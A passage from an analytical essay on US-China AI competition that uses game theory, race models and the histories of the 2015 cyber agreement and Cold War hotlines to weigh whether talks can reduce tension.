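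China can retaliate by slowing or withdrawing the general licences for rare earths and other minerals that it promised in the truce. That would hurt American manufacturers quickly, but it would also give them and their government another reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Beijing could also order more of its companies to stop buying American chips. This would do less diplomatic damage, but Chinese developers would lose compute they can't yet replace.

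## The argument that talks can lower tension

Supporters of dialogue between Washington and Beijing think that the fears behind each side's restrictions are partly mistaken and that governments can correct the mistakes by talking.

Supporters of talks argue that rival governments know little about each other's aims and abilities, so each plans for the worst and alarms the other. Direct contact, they say, can correct some of these misjudgements and settle the terms of a deal that both would accept. It also lets a government explain an incident before the other side reacts. Each claim is plausible, but only under certain conditions.

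### How misjudgement feeds a rivalry

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the best-known account of the security dilemma. No world government enforces agreements between states, so each state protects itself, and many ways of doing so make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could threaten German trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

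Jervis argues that two failures of empathy make this worse. Officials overlook how frightening their precautions look to other countries, and because they think their peaceful intentions are obvious, they treat any objection as a sign of guilt. At Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson answered possible objections from abroad with a biblical saying: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Planners can also forget the peaceful option. A British army memo of 1903 compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the Persian-Afghan border, but didn't mention the possibility that neither would.

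The same errors are easy to make about AI. An American official who sees the chip controls as purely defensive may take chip smuggling as proof of China's military ambitions, even though a company that only wants to train a chatbot needs the same chips.

Rivals can fail to agree for reasons other than fear. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. They also face commitment problems, because they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain once it no longer suits them. The same reasoning applies to trade conflicts. Washington doesn't know how many smuggled chips China has, and Beijing doesn't know how good the unreleased American models are. Talks could reduce the uncertainty on both sides. But if Washington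 sold China more chips in return for a promise not to use them for weapons, it couldn't take the chips back if Beijing changed its mind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems are the greater danger, since they could give a state a reason to attack before its rival develops superintelligence.

Whether the two sides know about each other's misreadings also matters. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) presents a model in which public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap both sides in conflict. This supports a modest kind of dialogue, in which each government tells the other what it thinks it saw.

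### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain themselves, by holding back a dangerous model until they have tested it, or to race. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with the American value first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, but each does worst if it holds back alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

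Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's view, that China will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two thirds. At *p* = 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so Washington races. If talks raise *p* to 0.8, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so Washington shows restraint. Its interests are the same, and only its belief about China has changed. Beijing faces the same calculation.

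If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it brings a decisive military lead, the expected value of racing becomes 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than 4*p* for every probability *p*. Even a government that is certain the other will restrain itself gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so reassurance alone can't solve it and the payoffs have to change.

Verification and penalties can change the payoffs. If inspectors would catch a secret race 80% of the time and the penalty would reduce the cheat's payoff by 2.5, the expected loss is 2, and the payoff from racing alone falls back to 3. The game is then a Stag Hunt again, in which restraint is the better choice only if each side thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to show restraint. Some trust is still necessary, but verification can reduce how much. If early warning lets the restrained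 side catch up, so that its worst outcome is 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half.

Repetition can also help. With the Prisoner's Dilemma numbers, a government that races gains 1 now, but loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by racing too. Jervis therefore recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. This works less well if a single round could decide the contest or if cheating stays hidden for long.

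### Why words may not be enough

A government will promise restraint whether it intends to hold back or to race. Economists call such a promise cheap talk because it requires no sacrifice and binds no one. It is therefore unclear how talks could raise one government's estimate of the chance that the other will show restraint from 0.5 to 0.8.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can convey some information if the two sides' interests overlap. The better-informed side can credibly report a range, but not an exact value. Suppose a government's AI programme has a strength between 0 and 100, and its rival thinks every value equally likely. The government would like the rival to act as if the figure were 10 points higher. The rival knows this and won't believe an exact number. In the standard version of the model, where losses grow with the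 square of the error, the government can credibly convey only whether the figure is above or below 30. If it wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, it can't credibly convey anything.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that a speaker can reveal everything to a listener with the same interests, but nothing useful to one whose interests are directly opposed.

A state can reassure a rival more convincingly by doing something that a hostile state would be unwilling to imitate. According to Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, these "costly signals" can work if trustworthy states are willing to risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. In AI, a state might send such a signal by letting the other side's experts test a model before release, or by lifting an effective restriction.

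How much a cooperative gesture reveals about a state's intentions depends on how much is at stake. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains this with Kydd's two-round model. If little is at stake in the first round, a hostile state will cooperate so that it can cheat later, when there is more to win. If too much is at stake, even a well-meaning state won't risk cooperating. Between these extremes, only a well-meaning state is willing to cooperate.

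Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students, who played for small sums of money. When the opening round was worth a fifth of the final one, fewer than 60% of cooperative moves came from well-meaning players; when it was worth twice as much, nearly 85% did. The signals worked, but less well than the theory predicts. When players began with only a one-in-three chance of facing a well-meaning partner, pairs who both meant well still failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at middling stakes. The experiment gave the theory favourable conditions, and trust between Washington and Beijing is low, though students in a laboratory may not behave as governments do.

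According to *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, a leader's statement can be credible if companies make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. If Trump and Xi announced a lasting chip agreement, for example, companies would sign contracts and build factories based on it. A leader who then broke the agreement would hurt companies at home.

### When more knowledge makes a race more dangerous

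Even honest information can backfire. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Enmity measures how much a team hates losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

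The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

More knowledge raises the risk because teams that discover they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. But talks may also change enmity. If talks only reveal capabilities, the risk in this example rises from 33% to 42%. If they also halve enmity, it falls to 23%. The three researchers recommend building trust and note that secrecy can hinder agreements.

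Their model assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It also starts with two states that choose how much safety to sacrifice, but the state with the better score is only more likely to win. In this model, knowing the rival's capability is more dangerous than not knowing it only if small leads are nearly decisive. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because states that find themselves far apart in capability compete less.

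The historical evidence on whether knowing more about a rival slows a race is mixed too. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviets had only four. By then the United States had 40, and it went on to build more than 1,000. Better information might have slowed that race. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 made the Americans hurry, because it showed them that the Soviet programme was ahead of theirs.

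The effect of talks about AI depends largely on what they reveal. The best published Chinese and American models are already visibly close, but details of unreleased models could set off another Sputnik reaction. Evidence that a certain kind of model is dangerous is more likely to help, because it makes racing together less attractive. In the Stag Hunt above, if both sides learn that racing together is worth 1 instead of 2, the confidence each needs that the other will cooperate falls from two thirds to one half.

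Two recent models examine whether rivals will slow down without an outside authority. They describe companies, but the economists who built them think they may also apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies develop a technology that could destroy both their businesses, and each can permanently stop developing it. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger grows large enough, both stop in time. If they find out slowly, they may race until disaster. Trust also matters. When each company thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

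*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, models companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed pace. In one example, a year of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by 10%, a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 6%, and safety research moves at half the companies' full speed. Whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, disaster has the same probability of striking each year. If that probability is below 2%, the companies can't sustain joint restraint. Above 5%, they can sustain it however long they can hide their progress. Between those levels, the outcome depends on how long progress can stay hidden. At 2.2% a year, with future profits discounted at 5%, restraint survives only if hidden progress comes to light within about two years. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a dialogue might do more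 good by opening laboratories to outside evaluators than by collecting promises.

### Objections to talking

**Talks buy time for the weaker side.** Hostile players in the experiment cooperated while the stakes were low, and a hostile government could do the same. An American sceptic can point out that China needs time to build more chips, so any restriction Washington postpones for the sake of talks helps Beijing. A Chinese sceptic can answer that the United States is using its lead in compute to move further ahead while it talks about safety. Both worries are reasonable if talks come with a pause, but they are much weaker for a meeting about incidents, because both sides can carry on as before.

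**Talks leak information.** A warning about a dangerous model also reveals to a rival that someone has built one. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem for AI laboratories and finds that even a fully verified warning can make a rival speed up if it suggests that the sender is ahead. But in Ding's model, warnings reduce the overall risk when a laboratory's only reason to send them is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory wouldn't otherwise accept the competitive disadvantage. Adding a confidential channel to a few recipients also makes rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. Governments could apply the same idea by sharing how to recognise and stop a dangerous system, but not how to build it.

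Sceptics also worry that talks reward bad conduct, and the 2025 truce gives them some evidence, since China's rare-earth controls helped it win the suspension of the affiliates rule. Jervis, known for explaining needless conflict, gave a related warning. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, and their efforts to conciliate him helped bring disaster. But in both cases concessions rewarded the pressure, and a meeting held every three months regardless of events does not reward either side's conduct.

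Irregular meetings are easier to use as bargaining chips than regular ones. If one government plainly wants the talks more, the other can threaten to cancel them unless it gets something in return. Jervis also noticed that a state that stresses how much it gains from cooperation invites its partner to ask for more. The best protection is probably to keep the talks technical and dull, hold them between low-ranking officials, and leave them out of any trade package. The drawback is that such officials can't settle anything important.

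The most fundamental objection is that the two countries want incompatible things. Offensive realists, who think states can never be confident of each other's intentions, expect rivals to compete however much they talk. If the two countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the realists are right that reassurance won't change it. But governments also use talks to negotiate new payoffs. *The IAEA Solution*, a model by Stafford and Trager (2022) named after the UN's nuclear agency, describes a bargain in which the weaker side gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer if both sides do better by keeping it. Washington would find such an offer hard to make while it is trying to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

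### Markets and accidents

Governments can have opposed interests in one area and common interests in another. If a ministry in Brazil buys a Chinese system, an American company loses a sale. Both governments understand this, so there is no misunderstanding for talks to clear up. Talks could still produce rules for the competition, such as notice before a new export control, but they are unlikely to make either side want the contract less.

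Accidents are different because neither government wants them. Suppose the AI agent breaks into an American power company from servers in China, and American officials initially think there is a 40% chance that the attack was deliberate. A Chinese denial shouldn't change this estimate, because a guilty government would deny it too. But Chinese officials could switch off the servers within an hour and hand over the records. If an innocent government would do this nine times in ten and a guilty one twice in ten, the estimate should fall to about 13% if they do it and rise to about 84% if they do nothing. So an incident channel can make a crisis worse if one side doesn't respond.

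The two areas partly overlap. The records might expose a company's trade secrets, and a government in the middle of a trade dispute may not want to help. A channel is therefore more likely to work if officials agree beforehand on what they will share.

### Signs that a dialogue is working

Restrictions and hostile statements can become less frequent for reasons unrelated to an AI dialogue, such as a trade truce. The signs in the table are more specific to such a dialogue.

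| Sign | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contact survives a quarrel | Officials meet on schedule after a new restriction or accusation | A meeting during a friendly period |
| The incident channel works | Named contacts, test calls and a quick answer in a real case | An announcement that a channel exists |
| The two accounts match | Both governments publish the same commitments, with definitions and dates | Separate statements that differ on the main points |
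| Someone accepts a cost | A government shares records, admits inspectors or gives up a useful option | A promise to do what it had already planned |
| Behaviour changes | Notice before new measures, narrower retaliation, questions before accusations | Warmer speeches |

A dialogue on accidents could pass the first two tests and be useful even if both governments keep tightening export rules. A dialogue presented as a way to limit the race itself has to meet a higher standard. Someone would have to give something up, and the other side would have to be able to check that behaviour had changed.

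Outsiders will miss some of the evidence that talks lower tension, since governments may keep a successful call secret. A year without a crisis is also hard to interpret, because there may have been no serious incident to misread. The most informative cases will be those where one government had good reason to suspect the other but contacted it before acting.

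## Two earlier tests: the 2015 cyber agreement and the crisis hotlines

The United States and China have already tried two kinds of agreement that people now propose for AI. In 2015 they promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and since 1998 they have set up several crisis telephone lines. The promise worked for a while, though it is hard to say how much of the improvement it caused. The lines have often failed when one side most wanted to use them. The United States and the Soviet Union did better with their own hotline and with a set of rules for warships.

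### The promise and the threat behind it

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. The US government accepted that every state spies for its own security but objected to states stealing secrets to help their own companies. Beijing called this position hypocritical, especially after the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American spying in 2013.

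Talks alone had achieved little. According to RAND, an American research institute, the two governments began formal negotiations on cyber issues in 2013, and China broke them off in 2014 after the United States indicted several Chinese military officers for hacking.

In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of foreign hackers and those who profited from their thefts. At the end of August, a month before Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington, Fortune (2015) relayed a report that the administration was considering "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's top security official, who met the homeland security secretary, the FBI director and the national security adviser between 9 and 12 September, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration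 Officials' Meeting* (2015). Hackett (2015) reported in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* that the administration held off on the sanctions after an all-night session but kept them as an option.

Obama and Xi announced the cyber agreement on 25 September 2015. They promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). The promise didn't cover spying on governments or armed forces, and it didn't define where commercial spying ended. A stolen design for navigation software, for example, could help both an airline supplier and an air force.

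The 2015 promise required almost no change from the United States, which said it had never stolen secrets for its companies. China did have to change, and in return it got a state visit without sanctions. A mutual limit on AI would be harder to agree on because both sides would have to give something up.

### The follow-up meetings

The two presidents also set up a dialogue between ministers, to meet twice a year. The American co-chairs presented it as a way to ensure that both sides kept their commitments. Lynch and Johnson wrote in *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch* that the co-chairs had told the Chinese government that "their words must be matched by actions".

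Much of the dialogue's work was practical. At the first meeting, in December 2015, ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request for help with a hacking case should contain and how quickly the other side should answer. They also planned a joint exercise with imaginary incidents, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). Officials held the exercise the following April. The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016) reported that in June 2016 they agreed how a cyber hotline would work and planned to test it before September. The hotline was open by the third meeting, in December 2016. At that meeting, the ministers renewed the original promise and decided to keep a joint status report on individual cases, according to the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime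 and Related Issues* (2016).

The hotline therefore took more than a year to set up, even though both presidents supported it. Officials were to use it when a request for help in a hacking case ran into trouble, so it was more a channel for complaints than a way to stop a war.

These meetings could show whether the Chinese police answered American letters, but the United States had to rely on its intelligence agencies and private security companies to learn whether Chinese hackers had stopped stealing. The threat of punishment also remained. In November 2015 a senior Justice Department official said that charges or sanctions were still possible if China broke the agreement, according to PBS's *Chinese hackers could face U.S. criminal charges says DOJ official* (2015).

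The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a new one, which met in October 2017 and repeated the promise. It apparently never met again.

### FireEye's count

The best public data on the result come from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It records 262 compromises, or successful remote entries into a victim's network, by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 were in American networks and 80 were in networks in 25 other countries.

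The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The number of active groups fell too. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 in 2013, but between September 2015 and June 2016 it saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

The monthly figures appear to count intrusions in progress, because 60 or 70 new ones a month would soon have added up to more than 262. An intruder who stayed in a network for ten months would then be counted ten times, so the count would also fall if companies removed intruders faster. The figures for the most recent months are probably too low, because many intrusions from the spring of 2016 would still have been undiscovered that June. FireEye's investigators reported that companies hit in 2015 typically took 146 days to discover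 a break-in. But the decline began two years earlier, so this delay can't explain it.

FireEye could see only the networks it had access to, and it published no similar count for, say, Russian hackers. That comparison would have shown whether better defences were reducing hacking in general.

The report also describes ten cases from the months after the agreement. In one, three groups entered the networks of four companies in the semiconductor business. In another, a group collected data on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to copy it out of the network. FireEye didn't confirm that the intruders took trade secrets in any of these cases, but they were still targeting companies.

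### Why the number fell

The agreement can't have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier. FireEye called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" and gave more weight to Xi's reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure.

The timing of the decline fits well with American pressure as a cause. The count was still high in April 2014, the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers on 19 May, and the decline began that summer. But the officers were in China and never stood trial. Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* argues that the policy of indictments looks like a "spectacular failure" as a deterrent. According to The Hill's *China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test*, some analysts think Beijing reacted by moving commercial spying from the army to the Ministry of State Security, its civilian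 spy agency.

Chinese military reform fits the timing about as well. In 2013 Xi began an anti-corruption campaign whose targets included officers who used state resources for their own purposes. In February 2014 he took charge of a new body for internet security. An army hacker who sold stolen designs on the side would have had good reason to stop. At the end of 2015 Xi also put the army's cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force, though most of the decline had happened by then. If reform was the main cause, Xi was already curbing the hacking when he made his promise to Obama.

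Chinese hackers may also have become harder to catch. The Ministry of State Security's hackers were more skilled than the army's, so some of the missing intrusions may have gone undetected.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that diplomacy mattered nonetheless. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. Segal and Laskai also report in *A New Old Threat* that while Chinese attacks on American networks fell in 2015, attacks elsewhere rose, particularly in Southeast Asia. It is not obvious why a general clean-up of the army would spare American companies but not Vietnamese ones. Most likely, pressure and reform began the decline, and the agreement then gave Beijing a reason to limit hacking of American companies for another year or two. Nobody has managed to measure the agreement's effect separately.

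### How far the theft came back

For a while, well-informed Americans thought China was keeping to the 2015 cyber agreement. Security executives and government advisers said so in June 2016, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still thought so in July 2018, according to Mitchell's *CSIS' Lewis* (2018).

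By the end of that year the American government disagreed. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said on 1 November, "Obviously that commitment has not been kept." The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) cited the security company CrowdStrike, which said that Chinese state hacking was growing in pace and volume, and FireEye, which said that dormant groups had become active again. It also cited a Department of Homeland Security warning about attempts to enter companies that manage other firms' computer systems, through which a hacker can reach many customers at once. The department had linked this method to a Chinese group called APT10.

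The trade office wrote this report to justify tariffs, and some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. The report highlights an indictment of Chinese intelligence officers and hackers for stealing jet-engine technology from aerospace companies, but the hacking it describes ran from 2010 to May 2015, before the agreement. A 2017 indictment is more relevant because it describes the theft of files in early 2016 from Trimble, an American maker of satellite-navigation equipment. However, the accused worked for a Chinese security company, and prosecutors didn't allege that the Chinese state had directed them.

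This is the difficulty with a promise not to "knowingly support" theft. An American official would have to show that the Chinese government knew about the hacking and that it meant to help a company. The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith pointed out, when intelligence officials first reported continued hacking, that the public couldn't tell whether China had broken its word. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) found little evidence of intrusions that plainly violated the terms, and suggested that the wording had encouraged hackers to hide their links to the state better. Later that year the Australian Strategic Policy Institute judged China to be clearly or probably in breach of its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany, according to Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*

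Even so, hacking may not have returned to its old level. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported. Segal objects that the right measure is economic harm, not the number of attacks. One stolen engine design, for example, can cost more than fifty minor break-ins.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of the theft. Beijing may have meant all along to continue it with more skilled hackers, and used the agreement to win time and a successful visit. Or it may have lost interest in complying when relations worsened. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods and restricted Chinese investment in technology. Chinese officials could reasonably think that good behaviour no longer protected them from punishment. Better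 verification would help against a government that always meant to cheat, but one that complied to avoid sanctions needs to see that compliance still prevents them.

In *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, Burke (2021) suggests that the missing definition also did damage. The Trump administration began to describe economic security as part of national security. If Chinese officials reasoned the same way, they could treat the theft of almost any advanced technology as the kind of spying the agreement allowed.

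### The line between Washington and Moscow

The idea of a hotline predates the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, but the crisis persuaded the American and Soviet governments that they needed one. Khrushchev's long first offer of a settlement took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy and his advisers in full. Before they answered it, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with tougher terms, and they had to guess which letter to believe.

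Two months later, the United States proposed a direct link in a paper on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failed communication (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963. The *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* called the agreement a "limited but practical step".

The hotline connected teletype machines, which print typed messages, by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. A radio circuit served as a backup. There was no red telephone like the one in films. Each side wrote in its own language and translated what it received. Text was slower than speech, but it gave leaders time to think and made interpreting mistakes less likely. Operators sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so each side knew that the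 link worked and that someone was at the other end.

Each government also had to keep its part of the link running and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The American government wanted to reserve the link for emergencies moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

American and Soviet leaders first used their hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. They exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Israel said the attack was a mistake. President Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship from a carrier in the Mediterranean and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. Soviet ships were nearby, and without the message their commanders might have thought the United States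 was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance.

The two governments used the link again during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan and the 1973 war in the Middle East. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but his message had no visible effect. This record is consistent with the modest claim that supporters of dialogue make about accidents. The link let a leader explain a movement that the other side could misread, but it did not change what either government wanted.

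### Rules for warships

In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into one that followed American fleets around the world. The two navies' ships cut across each other's paths and pointed guns at each other, and in May 1967 Soviet destroyers twice scraped an American destroyer in the Sea of Japan. Leaders could not sort out such encounters by teletype, because captains had only minutes to react.

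The United States proposed talks in 1968. Two rounds of negotiation followed in 1971 and 1972, and the navies' own leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. The agreement banned shining searchlights on the other side's ships and simulating attacks on them, such as by aiming guns or missile launchers. Each navy had to give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies also developed signals that captains could use to tell each other they were about to turn.

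The two sides reported incidents through the naval attachés in their capitals, and admirals met every year to review them. The first review led to a 1973 protocol that also protected civilian ships. Incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). It gives no figures, so this evidence is weaker than FireEye's.

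The rules didn't stop all bad behaviour. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the USS *Harlan County* was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days, and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). But the Americans could name the rules they thought the Soviets had broken, and they knew whom to call. The American and Russian navies still held the annual review in 2018, according to the U.S. Navy.

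The agreement had a large gap because, at American insistence, it left out encounters between submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Submarines depend on staying hidden, and rules for them would have required each navy to reveal where they were. The two sides valued the secrecy of these vessels most, so they limited the rules to what their crews could see.

### The lines between Washington and Beijing

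China and the United States agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. In 1998 they also signed a maritime agreement that borrowed much from the US–Soviet one, including yearly consultations. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it recalled the Cold War, and the agreement left out the signalling system used in the US–Soviet one. It gave the two navies a place to discuss encounters but gave pilots and captains little guidance on what to do during them.

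On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island. American diplomats and officers called their Chinese contacts, but nobody answered for hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

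Some calls did get through in later years. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. Milley later told the Senate that his task was to calm the situation. This is the closest the two countries have come to using a hotline as its supporters intend, because one side learned of a dangerous misreading and corrected it before anyone acted.

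In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as Chinese territory. China cancelled talks between the two countries' regional commanders, talks on defence policy and the meetings under the maritime agreement. The two defence ministers still met in Cambodia that November, but the regular contacts did not resume.

The next test came on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States over several days. Washington called it a spying device, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined, CNN (2023) reported. The Chinese defence ministry said the shoot-down had "failed to create a proper atmosphere"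 for a conversation, according to The Washington Times (2023). The governments could still reach each other, since their top diplomats had spoken the day before, but China refused to use the military line that existed for incidents like this one.

Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met in California in November 2023. The two countries' top officers spoke in December, and the talks on defence policy and maritime safety resumed over the following months.

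### Why Beijing distrusts an open line

American officials most want the hotlines open when relations are worst. After the balloon incident, a Pentagon spokesman said open communication was important "in order to responsibly manage the relationship". On this view, both countries suffer if a collision turns into a battle, so neither is rewarding the other by taking a call.

Chinese officials think crisis hotlines can encourage risk as well as reduce it, and Chinese strategists often compare them to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. American planes and warships patrol near the Chinese coast, and China doesn't do the same off California. If a phone call can always contain the consequences of a collision, the patrols become less risky for the United States and it may send more of them. On this argument, uncertainty about what China would do is one of the few things that make American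 commanders careful.

In June 2023 Defence Minister Li Shangfu said that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace. Beijing also objected to the sanctions that the United States had imposed on Li in 2018 over arms purchases from Russia, and it refused to let him meet Austin while the sanctions remained.

The record doesn't support the insurance argument well, though the argument is coherent. American surveillance flights continued after the unanswered calls of 2001, and there is no public sign that patrols decreased while the channels were closed in 2022 and 2023. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. That count began almost a year before the channels closed, so the closure didn't cause the rise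 either. Pilots on both sides seem to have taken risks whether or not the channels were open.

Beijing's refusals make more sense as a form of pressure, because Washington wanted the calls more and suspending them did China little harm unless something went badly wrong.

### What an answer depends on

The table compares the arrangements on four points that seem to have decided how well they worked.

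| Arrangement | Penalty in reserve | Way to check | Who had to respond | Rules agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 cyber promise | Sanctions | Intelligence agencies and security companies | Ministers, at the dialogue | One promise, with key terms undefined |
| Washington–Moscow link | None | Hourly test messages | Staff on duty, who passed messages to the leader | Route, equipment and languages |
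| Incidents at Sea Agreement | The other navy could do the same | Crews saw what happened | Naval attachés, then admirals once a year | Banned actions, signals and notice periods |
| US–China military lines | None | Only by calling | Nobody without political approval | Few until 2014 |

A penalty matters most when one side profits from breaking the agreement. Companies gain from stolen designs, so Beijing needed a reason to forgo the theft. The Washington–Moscow hotline needed no penalty because neither government gained from an accidental nuclear war. The US–China hotlines were meant to work the same way, but Chinese leaders thought they gained something by staying silent.

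A hotline is also more reliable if it can deliver a message without the other side's consent. Kosygin's teletype printed Johnson's message whether he wanted it or not, while Austin had to request a call that Wei could decline. A government that wants to show its anger is much more likely to refuse a conversation than to switch off a machine, so an AI incident channel would be safer if warnings arrived in writing at an office that is always staffed.

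The person who answers needs authority too. In China the Communist Party leadership controls the armed forces, and an officer who speaks to the Americans before the leaders have agreed on a position risks his career. This probably explains some of the silence in 2001 better than hostility does. A more senior contact wouldn't solve the problem if he had to wait for the same decision. It would help more to give officers standing permission to confirm that they had received a warning, pass on basic facts and promise a reply by a certain hour, while their superiors were still deciding who was at fault.

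Rules agreed in advance make that permission easier to give, because the officer only has to apply them. By 2015 the United States and China had added rules for encounters at sea and in the air and a procedure for crisis communication, all voluntary. These measures were still in place when China turned down Austin's call.

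## The first AI talks, in 2024

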